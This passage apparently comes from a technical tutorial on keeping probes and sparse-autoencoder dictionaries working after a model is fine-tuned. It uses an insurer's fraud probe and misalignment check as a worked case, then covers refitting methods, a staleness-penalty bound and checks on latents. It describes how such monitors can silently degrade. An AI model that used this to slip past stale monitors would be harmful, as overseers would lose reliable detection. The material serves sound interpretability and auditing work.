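Testing all 60 would have cost $30,000, so a cutoff of 0.2 looks best. It also flagged all three failures among ten fine-tunes for a different line of business, which the insurer had kept out of the calibration. But catching 12 failures out of 12 is compatible with a false negative rate as high as 22%. At that rate the screen would cost about $36,000, more than testing all 60. The insurer therefore also runs the full test on a few unflagged derivatives each month, which adds to its calibration data and should reveal a high false negative rate.

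The new derivative moves the average score by 0.45, so the insurer runs the full test. It writes 200 fraudulent and 200 honest messages in the derivative's chat format and labels them. At its existing cutoff, the probe misses 46 of the fraudulent messages, or 23% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 29%), which is a failure by the insurer's definition.

The insurer also has to check whether the derivative has become harmful. The trait monitor would be a poor choice because Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA, and the supplier used full fine-tuning. Asking the 72 questions and grading the answers is simpler for a single model. One of the derivative's answers is misaligned, the same number as for the base model.

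The insurer can therefore consider using the derivative, but not with the probe as it stands. The probe still ranks messages almost as well as before (its AUROC is 0.92, compared with 0.93 on the base model), so the problem is probably the cutoff.

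## Refitting base-model tools after a derivative has drifted

The insurer can start with the smallest repair, a new cutoff. Suppose the probe's scores for fraudulent and honest messages follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.92, a lower cutoff would let the probe miss only 8% of fraud, as it did on the original model, while flagging about 28% of honest messages instead of about 25%. The new cutoff would therefore make the probe nearly as good as before. The insurer should choose it using part of its 400 labelled messages and check it on the rest, because any cutoff looks better on the messages used to choose it.

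A feature dictionary has millions of numbers, so repairing one takes more work.

### Reuse, refit or start again

Reusing an old dictionary with a warning makes sense when the direct test shows a small loss, or one confined to a few identifiable tokens. The warning should include the measured loss and the kind of text that produced it. Refitting means continuing to train the existing dictionary on the derivative's activations, while starting again means training a new one from random initialization.

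Refitting a base model's dictionary can take far less data than training a new one. A dictionary trained on the base Mistral-7B was refitted to the chat model using 5 million tokens of ordinary text. It then reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer latents per token. It also handled the very large activations that the original dictionary had reconstructed badly. The refit used 1/160 as much text but still took 1/10 as many training steps, because each step used a smaller batch.

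This was a first attempt with untuned settings, so fewer than 5 million tokens may be enough. But the researchers did not check whether the refitted latents were still interpretable, and they reported no refit for Gemma v1, where transfer had failed completely.

Google has since used refitting on a large scale. In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the team started all the dictionaries for chat versions of Gemma 3 from the base model's dictionaries, then refitted them on the chat models' responses to real users' prompts. They report that refitting is faster than training from scratch and lets them compare the base and chat dictionaries directly.

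The compute needed for a refit depends on how much text it uses. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) refitted 20 dictionaries in 185 GPU-hours, or about 9 each, with four passes through their training texts.

Training a new dictionary from scratch also loses the old numbering. Latent 4,071 in the new dictionary is unrelated to latent 4,071 in the old one, and even two dictionaries for the same model can share fewer than half their features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes the same problem for dictionaries of a model's output weights. Separate dictionaries for 32 training checkpoints had no common numbering, and a single dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Starting from scratch probably makes sense only for derivatives with a different activation width and for refits that fail the later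 checks.

### Cheaper ways to adapt a tool

One way to protect the old latents is to freeze them and add a few new ones. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, train a small second dictionary to predict the original's reconstruction error, then add the two outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, they added 1,024 latents for each new kind of text. On Russian text, unexplained variance fell from 0.55 to 0.28, and the model's loss with the reconstruction spliced in fell from 4.72 to 2.06.

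They also compared this with refitting the whole dictionary on a single subject, United Nations debates:

| Method | Unexplained variance, UN debates | Unexplained variance, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Extra latents | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Full refit | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The full refit matched the debates best but made the dictionary much worse on general text. Adapting a dictionary to a medical derivative should therefore involve either including ordinary text in the training data or adding latents to the frozen dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues changed only the text, not the model, so the labels of the frozen latents would still need checking on a derivative.

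Other methods train the dictionary to reduce the spliced loss. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains a dictionary for a further 25 million tokens to match both the activations and the model's output probabilities. This removed 20% to 50% of the loss that splicing adds. A rank-2 LoRA on the dictionary gave more than half of that benefit. On tests of individual latents, some scores rose and others fell. The dictionaries were for an unchanged model, so the experiment doesn't show how much drift such a small correction could repair.

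Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, do the reverse, leaving the dictionary fixed and training a LoRA on the model. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30% to 55% of the added loss. But someone who did this while auditing a supplier's derivative would be studying a different model from the one supplied. In most of these tests, the LoRA also changed only the layers after the dictionary. The dictionary's input activations then stay the same, so its reconstruction is no more accurate, and the loss falls because the later layers compensate better for its errors.

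It is also possible to leave the tools alone and translate the derivative's activations for them. Suppose a matrix $M$ and an offset $c$ convert the derivative's activation $h'$ into approximately the base model's activation $h$ for the same text. Then a base probe becomes

$$w \cdot h + b \;\approx\; (M^\top w)\cdot h' + (w \cdot c + b)$$

One map therefore refits every probe at that layer without labels, and a dictionary can take $Mh' + c$ as input directly. How well this works depends on the concept. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such maps to transfer steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma. The vectors controlled the language of a response, and they transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

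Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, extend this idea to many models. They build a shared space from four models by different developers and train probes and a dictionary there. Adding a new model then requires only one linear map into the space and one out of it. About 10,000 text positions were enough to fit the maps for OLMo-2-7B. The shared probes had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original four models, but the probe for bias dropped to 0.853.

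The method requires compatible models, and Kim and colleagues excluded those that were hard to align. A derivative should usually be compatible with its base model. A larger concern is that the map into the shared space is trained to match the other models' average. If the derivative learned a new concept during fine-tuning, that average has no counterpart for it, so the shared tools may miss it.

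### Five generations of a model's own text

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* is the most thorough test of refitting on models that drift step by step. Starting with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers had each model write about 5 million tokens, trained it on them, and continued this way with the resulting model for five generations.

Any further training changes a model, so the researchers also trained a control series. It began with the same model and used the same settings and number of tokens, but each generation trained on new real text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times.

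At each generation, the researchers tested the original dictionary and a copy refitted to that generation's activations. They report how much worse each dictionary did than in the control series. A gap of zero means training on the model's own text did no more damage than training on real text.

### The staleness penalty

When an old dictionary reconstructs a new model's activations badly, the activations may be harder to reconstruct, or the dictionary may be out of date. The staleness penalty, which is the old dictionary's error minus the error of the best refitted dictionary, measures the second effect.

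The researchers analyse it using a simpler relative of the SAE, which keeps the part of each activation that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the best subspace for the original model, $P_t$ the projection onto the best one for generation $t$, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance matrix of that generation's activations. A projection $P$ has an error of $\operatorname{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma_t]$, the variance outside its subspace, so the penalty is

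$$S_t = \operatorname{tr}[(I-P_0)\Sigma_t] - \operatorname{tr}[(I-P_t)\Sigma_t] = \operatorname{tr}[(P_t-P_0)\Sigma_t]$$

It can't be negative, because $P_t$ is the best choice for generation $t$. The angles $\theta_i$ between the old and new subspaces limit its size:

$$(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1-\lambda_d)\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i$$

Here $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_d$ are the variances along generation $t$'s principal directions, from largest to smallest.

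Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the dictionary keeps one direction. The new model's variance is 9 along its main direction and 1 along the other, so the best dictionary keeps the main direction and has an error of 1. If the old dictionary's direction is 30 degrees away from the main direction, its error is higher by (9 − 1) × sin² 30° = 2, which raises unexplained variance from 10% to 30%. With variances of 5.5 and 4.5, the same angle would add only 0.25 to the error, because the two variances are almost equal.

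If the variance grows equally in every direction, the best subspace doesn't change and the penalty is zero. In two dimensions the upper and lower bounds are equal, but in a real model they can be very far apart, because a few directions may have thousands of times the variance of the rest. The bound explains why rotation makes a dictionary stale, but it is too loose to predict how stale it becomes.

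The control series makes the penalty useful in practice. Refitting the dictionary as well as possible removes the penalty from both series, so the gap between them shrinks by the difference in their penalties. If refitting closes the gap, the old dictionary caused it. Any remaining gap means the activations have become harder to reconstruct.

### Results by depth and generation

The table summarises the gaps between each series and its control:

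| Model and layer | Original dictionary | Refitted dictionary | Probes on a few refitted latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 of 12 | Gap grew over the generations | Most of the gap closed | Still worse than the control |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | Almost no gap | Almost no gap | Almost no gap |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Moderate gap in later generations | Gap nearly closed | Mostly repaired |
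| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Large gap that kept growing | Gap nearly closed, with slightly too many active latents | No consistent trend |

The pattern in Pythia held across three dictionary sizes and three designs. The largest dictionary degraded the most, so a bigger dictionary does not protect against drift. In Gemma, the damage increased sharply with layer depth. The researchers suggest that early layers mostly track the form of the text, which changes less than its meaning when a model trains on its own output.

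The last column comes from 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. For each task, the researchers trained probes on the one, two or five most informative latents, and another on all latents. In Pythia, the probes on a few latents got worse over the generations, especially the probe on a single latent, and refitting did not repair them. The probe on all latents did about as well as in the control series, so the information was still there but spread over more latents. Someone relying on a single latent to detect French would have a worse detector, even though the reconstruction figures looked fine.

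Gemma's results were mixed. Refitting mostly repaired the probes at the middle layer, where the damage had been clearest. Of two tests that delete latents, one showed some remaining damage and the other showed no pattern. Training may partly explain why Gemma's results differed from Pythia's. Gemma's weights were stored in bfloat16, which can round away small updates, so Gemma may have changed less than Pythia.

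Each series was also a single training run, so another seed might give a different result. The researchers never trained a new dictionary on the later generations, so it is unclear whether doing so would have concentrated Pythia's information in a few latents.

### Perfect reconstruction with different latents

A rotation in two dimensions shows how reconstruction can be perfect while latents change meaning. Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates. One is 1 for French text and −1 for English, and the other is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal. The old dictionary has one latent for each coordinate. For simplicity, let latents be negative. Refitting turns both directions by 45 degrees:

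$$a = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad b = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

| Text | Old latents ($z_1$, $z_2$) | New latents ($a$, $b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal French | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Informal French | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Formal English | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Informal English | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. A probe on both new latents still identifies the language every time, because $a - b$ is 1.41 for French and −1.41 for English. But $a$ alone is zero for both informal French and formal English, so if the four kinds of text are equally common, a probe on $a$ is right 75% of the time, compared with 100% for a probe on $z_1$. The label "French" is also now wrong if it was carried over to $a$.

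A real SAE is also trained with a sparsity penalty, which keeps few latents active and rules out many rotations. Here the penalty would favour the new dictionary, because it uses only one latent for each text and the old one uses two. The example shows only that refitting can change what latents mean, and Gemma's results suggest that it often doesn't do much harm.

### Better reconstruction and worse detection

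Dugan and colleagues' text detectors are a practical example of good reconstruction with poor performance. They wanted to tell AI-written text from human writing using dictionary latents that people can understand. They built one detector on Gemma-2-2B's published dictionaries and another on copies refitted to the same model's activations on the training texts. For a third, they first fine-tuned Gemma to detect AI text and then refitted the dictionaries to the fine-tuned model. The last three columns give AUROC:

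| Dictionary | Unexplained variance | Familiar kinds of text | New texts, COLING | New texts, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, base model | not given | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Refitted, base model | 11% to 15% | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Refitted, fine-tuned model | 3% to 5% | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

The dictionaries with the best reconstruction gave the worst detector on both sets of new texts. Refitting doesn't seem to be the cause, since refitting to the base model did no harm and helped on COLING. The fine-tuned model did poorly on the new COLING texts, with an AUROC of 0.856, and its dictionaries had the same weakness.

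The unexplained variances come from two different models, so they don't show that one set of dictionaries is better. Fine-tuning for a single yes-or-no question may have made the activations simpler and so easier to reconstruct. At the deepest layer tested, the fine-tuned model's dictionary used about 7 latents per token and the base model's used 74.

### Checks after refitting

Anyone who wants to use individual latents from a refitted dictionary should run three checks on it, and run the same checks on the original dictionary with the base model as a baseline.

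1. Label the latents again. Dugan and colleagues have a language model describe each latent from texts on which it fires strongly, weakly or not at all. The language model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other texts. Testing the old labels this way first would show which ones need replacing. A high score is not conclusive, because about half of the descriptions that the team examined more closely were too broad.
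2. Repeat the probes with one, two and five latents, and with all of them. If only the probes on a few latents get worse, the information has spread out. It is also worth testing the particular latents that people already use, since the best latent for a task may now be a different one.
3. Repeat the causal tests. In one standard test, a probe learns to identify professions from data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Deleting the latents for gender should make the probe more accurate on balanced data. Another test deletes the latents for one category and checks that the probes for other categories still work.

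Dugan and colleagues also test latents by using a language model to rewrite a document without one feature, such as numbered lists. They then compare the change in the detector's score with the change they expected from that latent. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. A latent's label can therefore be accurate even when its effect is hard to predict.

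The texts used for all these checks should include the derivative's usual material, some general text, and some text not used in the refit. If the probes on all latents work but the other checks fail, the dictionary is still usable for classification, but not for explaining or steering the model through single latents. That is a good reason to train a new dictionary and see whether it does better.
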